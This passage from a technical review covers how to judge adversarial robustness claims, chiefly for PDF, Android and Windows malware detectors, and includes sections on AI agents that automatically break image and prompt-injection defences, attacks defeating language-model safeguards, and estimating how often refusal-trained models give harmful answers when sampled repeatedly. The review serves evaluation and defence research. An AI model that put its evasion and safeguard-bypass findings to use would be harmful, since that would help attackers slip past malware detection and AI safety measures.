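A standard automated attack could not replace these checks. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of it that differ only in the loss. Against one of the seven defences, the first version cut accuracy to 3% and the second left it at 68%. Against another, which uses an SVM with an RBF kernel, the two versions cut accuracy to 2% and 20%. This SVM gives nearly the same low scores to all inputs far from its training data, so the second loss stopped working. SL2013 also uses an RBF kernel, and some attacks on it could fail for the same reason.

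Pintor and colleagues also checked two attacks on malware detectors. One targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. The attack altered each program's structure without changing what the program does, and had evaded MalConv on 74 of 100 malicious programs. The checks produced three warnings, including one that the attack had found and then discarded evasive versions of 12% of the programs. If that means 12 of the 100, returning the best result found would by itself raise the evasion rate to 86%. Pintor and colleagues recommended this change and a better gradient, but reported results only for the original attack.

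The other target was an Android detector that used a linear SVM, and the attack tried to evade it by adding objects to apps. With up to five additions allowed, the detector still classified 58% of the samples correctly and the checks gave no warning, while with 25 it classified none correctly. The attack had worked properly both times, so there was no fault for the checks to detect, and the 58% reflected only the small number of additions allowed.

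A warning doesn't prove that a defence is weak either. For each of six further defences, attacks without a size limit failed on two to ten of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable, but they did not break the defences with stronger attacks.

### Language models as attackers

Until recently, experts had to adapt attacks to new defences themselves. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language-model agents can do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

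In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations, at a cost of at most a few dollars each. Attacks on the others often failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the implementations. The agent got only 31 of the 51 running in the form the attack needed, and obtained a gradient for 22. No model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

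Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results in the conference version later that year. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The models may have seen published breaks of some of these defences in training, although in the first version, giving an agent the attack paper had made little difference. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their copies may be simplified or badly tuned, so breaking one does not settle whether the original defence works. The scores come from 2025 models, and newer ones will probably do better.

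Agents can also improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing white-box attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but did much worse without the library. Human-written tools also vary widely in performance. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared over 100 implementations of gradient attacks on image classifiers and found that only a few outperformed all the rest.

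A newer attack isn't always a stronger one. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attack that adapts to defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Five defences had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks near zero, and the adaptive attack raised it against four of them. But *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for agents, reports that the same adaptive attack did little better than the original attacks when a different model ran the agent. For that reason, the paper leaves the result out of its stress tests, and it limits the finding to that attack and model.

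None of these agents attacked a malware detector, where each attempt may need a sandbox run and most random changes break the file, so their success rates can't be carried over. Their results are still a reason to rerun old tests that reported robustness, because a better search may find evasive files that an earlier one missed. For example, a stronger search could add to the 84 seeds on which Tong and colleagues evaded SL2013. Those 84 remain successes as long as the detector stays the same, even if later searches fail on them.

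## What can be inferred from a search that finds nothing?

In Tong and colleagues' rerun, the automated search failed to evade the binary version of PDFrate on all 100 seeds. One success would have proved that the detector was not robust for that seed, but the failures are much weaker evidence that it is robust, because robustness means withstanding every change an attacker is allowed to make, and a search tries only some of them.

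*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) separates the two claims formally, for a classifier h and an input x with the correct label y. In simplified form:

robust at x: h(x) = y, and no permitted variation x′ has h(x′) ≠ y

attack failed at x: among the permitted variations that the attack produced, none has h(x′) ≠ y

If the classifier is robust at x, every attack on x fails. A failed attack shows that the classifier is robust at x only if the attack tried every permitted variation, which is feasible when there are few of them.

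Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same point about computer security in general. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. He adds that observation therefore can't refute a claim of insecurity unless the claim has a time limit. He had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone might still guess it tomorrow. Similarly, no number of failed searches can refute the claim that a detector has evasive samples somewhere. A test can settle narrower claims, for example that a particular attack with a given budget succeeds on fewer than 5% of seeds of a certain type.

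### What failed random tries rule out

The simplest search draws variants of a seed at random. Suppose the draws are independent and each variant has the same unknown chance p of being evasive. All n variants then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 300 failed variants, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance that a variant succeeds. If the true chance were 1%, another 300 tries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A tester with 300 failures therefore can't rule out that a colleague repeating the work would probably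 succeed.

Dang and colleagues' random search evaded Hidost on every seed, but it needed an average of about 1,550 sequences of random changes per evasion. On a seed that needs the average number, the first 300 sequences would all fail about 82% of the time. A tester who stopped there would correctly report that each sequence had less than a 1% chance of evading the detector, although the same search would probably succeed within a day.

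Even a tiny bound on the success rate per try can be weak evidence of robustness. In the earlier example, a single pair of words defeats a hypothetical spam filter on every message, yet the tester had a 37% chance of finding nothing in 500,000 tries. The bound would then be six in a million per try.

The formula does not apply to guided searches. EvadeML, the genetic search, builds each generation from the best files so far, so its roughly 960 variants per seed share many of their changes. If the search settles early on changes that don't work, the last 500 failures may add almost no evidence to the first 50. The chance of success also changes as the search proceeds, so there is no single p to bound. A tester can instead treat a whole run, with fresh random choices, as one try. If 20 such runs on the same seed all fail, the 95% bound on the chance that a run succeeds is 14%. This requires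 runs that share nothing, but Xu and colleagues' program carried sequences of changes over from one seed to another.

Nor does the bound cover variants that the sampler can't produce, such as files with an object deleted when the program only inserts content.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, recommends reporting the search procedure along with any failed attack. It also gives conditions under which a finite search is a good substitute for an attacker who can make any permitted change, including that the candidates cover the permitted region closely enough. These conditions hold only within a local linear approximation, and there is little reason to expect such an approximation to work for malware detectors, since deleting one object can change many features at once.

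### Variants and seeds

A tester can also apply the formula to seeds, where it bounds the share of similar seeds on which the same search would succeed. The search found no evasion of the binary version of PDFrate in 100 seeds, so the 95% upper bound on that share is about 3%. This bound doesn't apply to other attacks, and some in the same study did better.

The 3% bound also assumes that the 100 seeds were unrelated, but many were probably closely related. If they formed ten groups of near-copies, n would be closer to 10 and the bound closer to 26%.

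The number of tries per seed can matter just as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to language models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two of the models swapped places in the safety ranking when each request got more than 1,000 answers.

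These figures depend heavily on the automated judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### How much a failed search should change a belief

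The 3/n bound doesn't account for what the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds meant to be conservative can backfire when people use them in decisions. For example, a buyer who treated the bounds as evasion rates would prefer a detector tested on 300 seeds (1%) to one tested on 30 (10%), even though neither test had found an evasion. The paper recommends putting all available information into a prior, the probability assigned before seeing the result.

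Suppose a tester is 95% sure that an evasive sample exists for a seed, and that the search would find one 90% of the time if it did. The search fails. By Bayes' rule:

P(exists | failure) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.095 / 0.145 ≈ 66%

After a search that finds nothing, the tester should still put the probability that an evasive sample exists at about two-thirds. How far the search lowers that probability depends on the search's power, which is the probability that it finds an evasive sample if one exists.

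| Power of the search | Belief after it fails (95% before) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 16% |

The 90% could come from the search's record, but power on one detector need not carry over to another, or even to the same detector with a different threshold. Xu and colleagues' genetic search evaded two detectors on all 500 seeds. At PDFrate's lowered threshold of 0.35, it succeeded on 26% of seeds and EvadeHC on 35%. Evasion was therefore possible on at least 35% of seeds, so the genetic search's power was at most 26/35, or 74%. The random search succeeded on 5%, so its power was at most 14%.

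Another way to estimate the search's power is to plant evasive samples and count how many it finds, although planted samples may be easier to find than natural ones. Following good practice doesn't provide an estimate of power. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common mistakes and warns that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on it.

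Testers tend to overestimate a search's power, partly because they rarely learn what it missed. When a search finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find unless a better search later succeeds. Better searches often do find attacks that earlier ones missed. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. These results show that a careful developer's search can have very low power, but not what share of all null results are wrong, because the researchers in both studies chose which defences to attack.

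The 90% also should not be applied separately to each seed, because a bug in the attack, or a feature of the detector that blocks it, can stop the search on every seed at once. A hundred independent failures would all but rule out evasive samples. But if evasive samples exist either for all 100 seeds or for none, and the 90% is the chance that the search works on this detector at all, a hundred failures provide no more evidence than one. The probability that evasive samples exist then stays at 66%. A second search that worked differently would be more informative. If it also had a power of 90% and its reasons for failing were unrelated to those of the first, its failure would lower the probability from 66% to 16%.

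### Estimating what the search has not reached

A search that finds no evasive sample may still record how often it came across something new. Software testers use such records to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a forest. Each input is an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it causes a crash. If many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number:

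chance that the next input is a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs so far

If no input has caused a crash yet, the first one that does will belong to a new species. The estimate is therefore also an approximate upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

Böhme ran a guided fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crash and had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate was 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. The 3/n rule would have given a bound of 0.05 in a million after 12 hours, about 150 times lower than the Good-Turing estimate. But AFL builds new inputs from ones that reached new paths, so its inputs aren't independent.

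Good-Turing also assumes independent inputs from an unchanging distribution. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that it still did reasonably well on AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns, so an engineer who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too soon. The underestimate arises because the chance of finding a particular error rises as a guided search goes on.

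The estimate can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, treat pieces of code, instead of whole paths, as species, so one input can reach many species at once. In their hypothetical example, the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. Good-Turing counts each piece separately and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, of which there are three, so their estimate is 3/100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was about one-fifth of Good-Turing's.

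In principle, the method could work for detectors. A species would be a particular set of feature values together with the sandbox's verdict, since a detector normally gives the same decision for the same feature values. But with thousands of features, nearly every variant might be a new species, and the estimated limit would then be close to 100%.

An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem. Böhme notes that his statistical claims cover only inputs that the fuzzer AFL can generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The estimate therefore does not cover someone who writes a better search or adds a type of change that the tester's program lacked.

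### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. That probability may be above zero even if the tester has never seen the behaviour. Jones and colleagues use a small sample of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set:

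1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast for −log p is then about 2.7 at 10,000 queries, which means a highest p of about one in 460, and about 1.8 at 100,000 queries, or about one in 60.

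In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

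The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities. If a model gives 500 answers and none is harmful, the 3/n rule can only put the chance below 0.6%. Angell and colleagues get more out of 500 answers by sampling them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. They then correct for the difference:

estimated chance = average of [h × P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe version)]

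Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. With 500 samples, this method can estimate chances of around one in 10,000. It requires both models' probabilities for each answer, so an outsider who sees only the text can't use it.

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and they tested only attackers who don't adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even with no intention of attacking the model, can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who keeps the rewordings that help may therefore soon have queries far more effective than the forecast allows for.

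The alternative is to search for failures directly. Jones and colleagues object that such a search can miss failures and can also find failures too rare ever to occur in use. The objection about rarity is reasonable for ordinary users, who meet a failure only by chance, but it matters little for malware because an attacker can reuse a single evasive file.

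## Does training on evasive samples protect against attacks not seen in training?

A successful attack gives the detector's developer something useful, a malicious file that the detector gets wrong. Adversarial training puts such files back into the training set. Tong and colleagues ran this version of the loop on their PDF detectors:

1. Train a detector on malicious and benign files.
2. Attack it, starting from malicious files in the training set.
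3. Label every evasive sample malicious and add it to the training set.
4. Retrain the detector and return to step 2.
5. Stop after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the attack finds nothing new.

The retraining loop ends when the attack used in training stops succeeding. Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0, a malicious file scores 2, and each of three harmless features lowers its score by 3. An attack that adds only the first feature succeeds. After retraining, the detector ignores that feature, so the attack fails and the loop ends. Adding either of the other two features would still let the file evade detection.

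The attack may also stop succeeding because it needs more effort. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) hardened Android malware detectors with an attack program that improves with practice. When the program got the same amount of practice in every round, the number of new evasive samples collapsed after five rounds. When its practice doubled every five rounds, it kept finding new ones through all 15 rounds. A developer who kept the amount of practice fixed could easily have stopped after round five, thinking the hardening was complete.

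### Retraining on the automated search

Tong and colleagues hardened SL2013 with EvadeML, a genetic search that changes PDFs and tests them in a sandbox. They attacked 40 seeds in each round. The search showed clear signs of failing only after six rounds, and after ten it found no evasive version of any seed. On 100 seeds kept out of training, hardening cut the evasion rate from 84% to 4%. It cut the rate from 98% to 2% for Hidost and from 98% to 4% for the version of PDFrate that uses real-valued features. Running the search for more generations against the hardened SL2013 made very little difference. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed after hardening.

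These are large improvements, but the test closely resembled the training. All 140 seeds came from the same collection of 500, which exploit only two vulnerabilities, and EvadeML took its benign objects from the same few PDFs as the original study. A detector could do well on this test partly by learning to discount material from those PDFs.

MalGAN, a different attack, trains a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file, against a second network that imitates the target detector. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but sees only its decisions. MalGAN can't delete or replace anything, so it seems weaker than EvadeML. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN against the hardened SL2013 and Hidost and against the binary version of PDFrate, which they had never retrained because EvadeML had failed to evade it on any seed. MalGAN's evasion rate was 100% in most cases.

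Tong and colleagues did not create actual PDFs from MalGAN's output. They treated the attack as realizable because someone could add the corresponding objects to a file. That assumption is reasonable for SL2013 and Hidost, whose features record whether certain objects exist, but less certain for PDFrate. Even so, a detector that resists an attack with many kinds of changes can clearly fail against one with fewer, if it combines them in ways not covered in the detector's training.

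### Features the malware cannot lose

EvadeML needs a sandbox run for every variant, so much of the research on hardening uses a cheaper attack that changes the features directly. For detectors whose features are all 0 or 1, Tong and colleagues' version looks for the feature values that minimise:

score + λ × (number of features changed)

The attack changes one randomly chosen feature at a time and keeps a change if it lowers the score by more than λ, which is set to 0.005. When no single change helps, it starts again from another random point. Training on this attack reduced EvadeML's evasion rate to 38% for SL2013 and 30% for Hidost. These detectors had not been trained on EvadeML, so the training gave some general protection, though much less than training on EvadeML itself.

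One weakness of this method is that the attack may change features the malware needs. It can remove the script that carries the exploit, leaving the features of a harmless document. The training loop then labels those features malicious, so the detector learns from samples no attacker would send.

To prevent this, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they replaced the object with one from a benign PDF and tested again. If neither version behaved maliciously, they counted the feature as conserved for that file. They then pooled the results across files and dropped any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

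This left eight conserved features out of SL2013's 6,087, seven out of Hidost's 961 and four out of binary PDFrate's 135. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript, and the others include the path to the document's pages, which nearly every benign PDF also has. Ordinary statistical selection does not reliably find these features. When Tong and colleagues limited a linear SVM to eight features, only three of the conserved ones were selected, and all eight were included only when the limit was raised to 510.

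They then repeated the feature-space training without letting the attack change conserved features. The table shows evasion rates, with a dash where they gave no figure or the method did not apply.

| Attack and target | Ordinary | Trained on EvadeML | Feature-space training | Feature-space training, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvadeML on SL2013 | 84% | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| EvadeML on Hidost | 98% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
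| EvadeML on PDFrate, ordinary numbers | 98% | 4% | 0% | – |
| EvadeML on PDFrate, binary | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| MalGAN on SL2013, Hidost and binary PDFrate | – | 100% in most cases | – | 0% |
| Disguised names on PDFrate, ordinary numbers | – | 70% | 0% | – |
| Disguised names on PDFrate, binary | – | – | 0% | 2% |

The version of SL2013 trained on EvadeML samples resisted EvadeML better than the version trained with conserved features. But MalGAN never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features. A developer who tested only with EvadeML would have picked the version of SL2013 that does worse against other attacks.

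The choice of conserved features also matters. When only the JavaScript features were fixed, which an expert might assume are the important ones, EvadeML's evasion rate was 0% on SL2013, lower than with the full set, but 47% on Hidost.

The attack with disguised names writes the names of script-related objects in an equivalent form that PDFrate's feature extractor does not recognise. Tong and colleagues designed it to defeat the conserved features, and it always evaded a detector that used only those features. It evaded the binary PDFrate trained with those features held fixed on only 2% of seeds, so that detector must have learned to use other evidence as well. An improved version of the imitation attack that Šrndić and Laskov had used on PDFrate evaded the EvadeML-trained PDFrate with ordinary numeric features on most seeds, while the detectors with feature-space training remained robust.

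Reverse mimicry was harder to stop. This attack inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF and requires no knowledge of the detector. Tong and colleagues used 376 such files that still worked in their sandbox. The files evaded the detectors trained on EvadeML in most cases, and some also evaded detection based on the conserved features because their script was on a path that neither SL2013 nor Hidost checks. Retraining can't help a detector catch something its features don't record, and Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on PDF structure may be inherently difficult to harden.

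### A new attacker with familiar changes

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) also limits the training attack to what real malware can do, in this case to harden a machine-learning model from a commercial antivirus product. The model reads sandbox reports on Windows programs, including the files a program opens, the registry keys it changes and the commands it runs. The data contained 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three malware families.

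The attacker knew everything about the model and used reinforcement learning to train a program, rewarding it for sequences of changes that led to evasion. The program could add entries to a report or replace most kinds of entry, but it could not remove any because that might break the malware. With up to 1,000 changes, about the number of entries in an average report, it evaded the ordinary model 73.8% of the time. After the model went through 15 rounds of adversarial training, a newly trained program failed on every report. With 2,000 changes, adversarial training reduced the evasion rate from 80.2% to 1.6%. The model's accuracy on clean files rose from 99.0% to 99.1%.

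Training on a gradient attack that didn't check whether a real program could produce the result barely helped. The evasion rate was still 72.2% at 1,000 changes.

The new attacker makes this a better test than replaying old evasive samples, but it used the same learning method and permitted changes as in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible attack strategy succeeds with probability 1 − p. They present this as a way to guarantee robustness. The proof is sound, but applying it requires the best strategy, and the experiment had only a learned one, which may not be the best.

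The tests edited the reports directly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that each training session would have taken seven years if they had built and run a new binary after every change, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They checked by hand, on a few programs, that such changes can be made without breaking the malware.

McFadden and colleagues tested their hardened detectors against a different search method. They used seven types of detector and 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Their attack, REPLICANT, also uses reinforcement learning. It adds code from benign apps to malware, choosing from 3,143 pieces whose effects on the features are known. The unseen attack, APG, uses the same pieces but greedily adds whichever one lowers the detector's score most, then repeats. Both attacks had full access to the detector, including its scores.

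Training on APG protected poorly against both attacks, while training on REPLICANT protected fairly well against both. The figures are average evasion rates for the seven detectors after 15 rounds of hardening:

| Hardened by training on | Attacked with APG | Attacked with REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

For comparison, a REPLICANT attacker with full access had evaded the ordinary detectors almost every time (99.9%) in a related test.

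McFadden and colleagues' explanation is that APG keeps choosing from a small group of code pieces, so each round of training covers few ways to evade detection. REPLICANT tries many ways while it learns, and the researchers kept every evasive sample it found. The results for individual detectors fit this explanation. After a random forest (a collection of decision trees, like PDFrate's) was trained on APG's samples, APG evaded it on only 7.8% of samples, but REPLICANT evaded it on 77.4%. APG still evaded a linear SVM 100% of the time after the SVM was trained on APG's samples, but only 10.1% of the time after the same type of SVM was trained on REPLICANT's.

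HCC, a detector based on a neural network, is the one exception to the averages. After HCC was trained on REPLICANT, APG still evaded it on 51.2% of samples, slightly more than after it was trained on APG itself (46.6%).

### New kinds of change

McFadden and colleagues then gave the attacker code pieces that were absent from the detector's training data. They hardened detectors using half of the pieces and attacked them several times, each time giving the attacker another tenth of the full set. REPLICANT evaded the detectors trained on it 8.7% of the time when attacker and defender had the same pieces, and 91.3% of the time once the attacker had all of them. For detectors trained on APG, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

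Training on REPLICANT protects against an attacker who combines familiar pieces of code in new ways, but nearly all of that protection disappears when the pieces themselves are new. Real attacks are probably closer to the second case, because a malware author can take code from any benign app and has no reason to use the defender's collection. The 16.3% in the table was measured against an unseen attack, but a vendor should not quote it as protection against unseen attacks in general.

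Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared two attacks that have less in common, on a Windows malware detector that its operators update each month with many older labelled files and a few new ones. PGD uses full knowledge of the detector to change every feature slightly, within a fixed limit. MalGuise uses the detector's score and alters a program's control flow without changing what the program does.

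Without hardening, PGD evaded the detector 100% of the time and MalGuise 13%. Training on PGD samples cut PGD's evasion rate to as little as 3.2%, and training on MalGuise samples cut MalGuise's to 5.1% with little loss in detection of ordinary malware. But training on either attack gave no protection against the other.

The failure against MalGuise matters more because MalGuise modifies actual programs. PGD works only in feature space, so a detector can fail against it without being easy to evade in practice. Li and colleagues included PGD because existing defences for this type of detector had all assumed PGD attacks. Their result suggests that researchers could apply those defences exactly as described, report a large improvement and leave the detector as vulnerable to MalGuise as before.

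Malware and benign apps also change even when nobody is attacking a particular detector, so operators retrain on recent samples. McFadden and colleagues found that these updates can undo hardening. They updated hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps and attacked them with REPLICANT strategies learned in the original training period. The evasion rate averaged 19.4% over three years, compared with 0.1% for hardened detectors that received no updates. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the rate at 0.6%.

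But these low rates come from tests in which the attackers had stopped learning. When an attacker with full access could adapt to the hardened detectors, it evaded them 9.9% of the time on average. The two tests covered different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the attacker's ability to adapt probably explains most of the gap.

### The same attack can harden one detector and not another

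Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, varied the detector as well as the attack. They used a framework they built, Rubik, to train over 1,000 Android detectors, which took more than six months. The detectors were linear SVMs, decision trees and deep neural networks, trained on two datasets and two feature sets. One feature set, DREBIN, is very large, and any one app lacks most of its features, while the other, RAMDA, is much smaller and denser.

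Bostani and colleagues tested the detectors with 1,000 malicious apps and two realistic attacks. The attacker knows everything about the detector in PK-Greedy, but nothing about its inner workings in EvadeDroid. The researchers report the gain from hardening, which is the increase in the percentage of attacked apps that the detector still catches. The evasion rate falls by the same number of percentage points, but the rate itself also depends on how well the ordinary detector did. The table gives the gains for the neural networks.

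| Features | Trained on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| DREBIN | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

Neural networks trained on the same apps can give conflicting results. Results from DREBIN alone suggest that training on one attack does nothing against the other, while results with RAMDA and EvadeDroid suggest that protection carries over almost perfectly.

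To find the reason, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each attack changed each feature. In the RAMDA case, the changes that EvadeDroid made in training overlapped heavily with those that both attacks made in the test. Two attacks are more likely to change the same features when the feature set is small. REPLICANT's results also fit this explanation, because adding new code pieces gave the attacker features that training had not covered.

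They also tested the idea that hardening works by making a detector's decisions change more smoothly as its features change. For one decision tree, slightly increasing the number of changes allowed in training cut the share of attacked apps the tree caught from 58.1% to 18.8%, while their measure of smoothness hardly changed.

In Bostani and colleagues' tests, unrealistic attacks were sometimes better for training than realistic ones. Training the DREBIN neural network on JSMA, which changes features without regard to whether an app could have them, gave it a gain of 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid. Training on either realistic attack gave much narrower protection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had found the opposite with their gradient attack, and argue that developers should train only on changes that an attacker can really make. This advice suits their detector,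 because its sandbox reports vary greatly in length and have a structure that most arbitrary changes would break. It is too strong as a general rule, since the unrealistic samples in Bostani and colleagues' tests sometimes included useful examples that the realistic attacks did not produce.

Fernando Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro co-wrote the antivirus study, Rubik and REPLICANT, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from separate research groups using different methods. The experiments differ in the model, the features, the changes allowed and how different the unseen attack was from the one used in training, so any claim that adversarial training does or does not generalise needs to state all four.

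The tests also don't cover attacks that exceed the budgets used in training. Bostani and colleagues allowed the same number of changes in training and in the attack, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also kept their budgets the same. Real malware doesn't have to resemble its original form, so an attacker may make more changes than these tests allowed.

### The cost on ordinary files

Chen and colleagues warned in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2020) that earlier retraining had raised the false positive rate to 85% for PDF malware detection and 67% for Android. Such detectors resist evasion mainly by flagging most files, whether malicious or benign.

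The later results look much better, but the usual summary figures can be high even when a detector has serious weaknesses. Tong and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. A detector that caught no malware at false positive rates below 1% and all of it above that would have an AUC of 99%, but it would catch no malware for a provider that can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand benign files.

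Feature-space training had a similar but milder effect. Hidost's AUC stayed above 99%, but it caught considerably less malware at false positive rates below 1%. PDFrate with numeric features also lost detection at rates below 1.5%, although EvadeML could no longer evade it. Holding the conserved features fixed during training reduced these losses. SL2013 then kept an AUC above 99.9%, with a slight loss at extremely low false positive rates, and Hidost reached about 99.8%. Hidost trained on EvadeML samples still detected more malware at the lowest false positive rates, so the broader protection reduced ordinary detection somewhat.

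Tong and colleagues also left every detector's threshold at zero in the EvadeML tests instead of adjusting the thresholds to equalize false positive rates. Retraining on evasive samples tends to make a detector more likely to flag files that look benign, so part of the fall in evasion may come with extra false positives.

The Android studies use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In McFadden and colleagues' first month of testing, the average F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after training on REPLICANT and to 77.3 after training on APG. The score of SecSVM, a linear detector already designed to resist evasion, fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years without updates, the detectors trained on REPLICANT averaged slightly higher than the ordinary ones, at 29.5 compared with 26.7, but both scores are poor.

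In Bostani and colleagues' tests, how much F1 a model lost by training on evasive samples depended mostly on the type of model. The neural networks lost almost none, but training a linear SVM on PGD lowered its F1 from 86.1 to 72.6 with DREBIN features and from 71.3 to 51.8 with RAMDA. Training on the realistic attacks kept the SVM within about one point of its original F1, but with DREBIN features it gained little protection, at most 9.7 points.

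The antivirus model's accuracy of 99.1% also leaves its false positive rate unknown. About a third of the programs in the dataset were benign. If the test files had the same mix and every error was a false alarm, the model would have flagged about 2.7% of benign programs. The true rate could be far lower, but a buyer can't judge from accuracy alone whether the hardened model would be usable.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing at three fixed false positive rates. Training on MalGuise versions of only the newer malware reduced the attack's evasion rate to 5.1% with few drawbacks. Adding MalGuise versions of the older malware reduced it to 3.2%, but malware detection fell by 32% to 44% and training took 76.8 times as long. Most operators would be worse off with the added training, because the detector would miss a great deal of ordinary malware while stopping only about two more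 of every hundred files that attackers had altered with MalGuise.

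## Can a detector be built so that adding content never helps the attacker?

Retraining did little to protect McFadden and colleagues' detectors from benign code that was absent from their training data, and no developer can train on all the code an attacker might borrow. The alternative is to build a detector whose score cannot fall when someone adds content of any kind.

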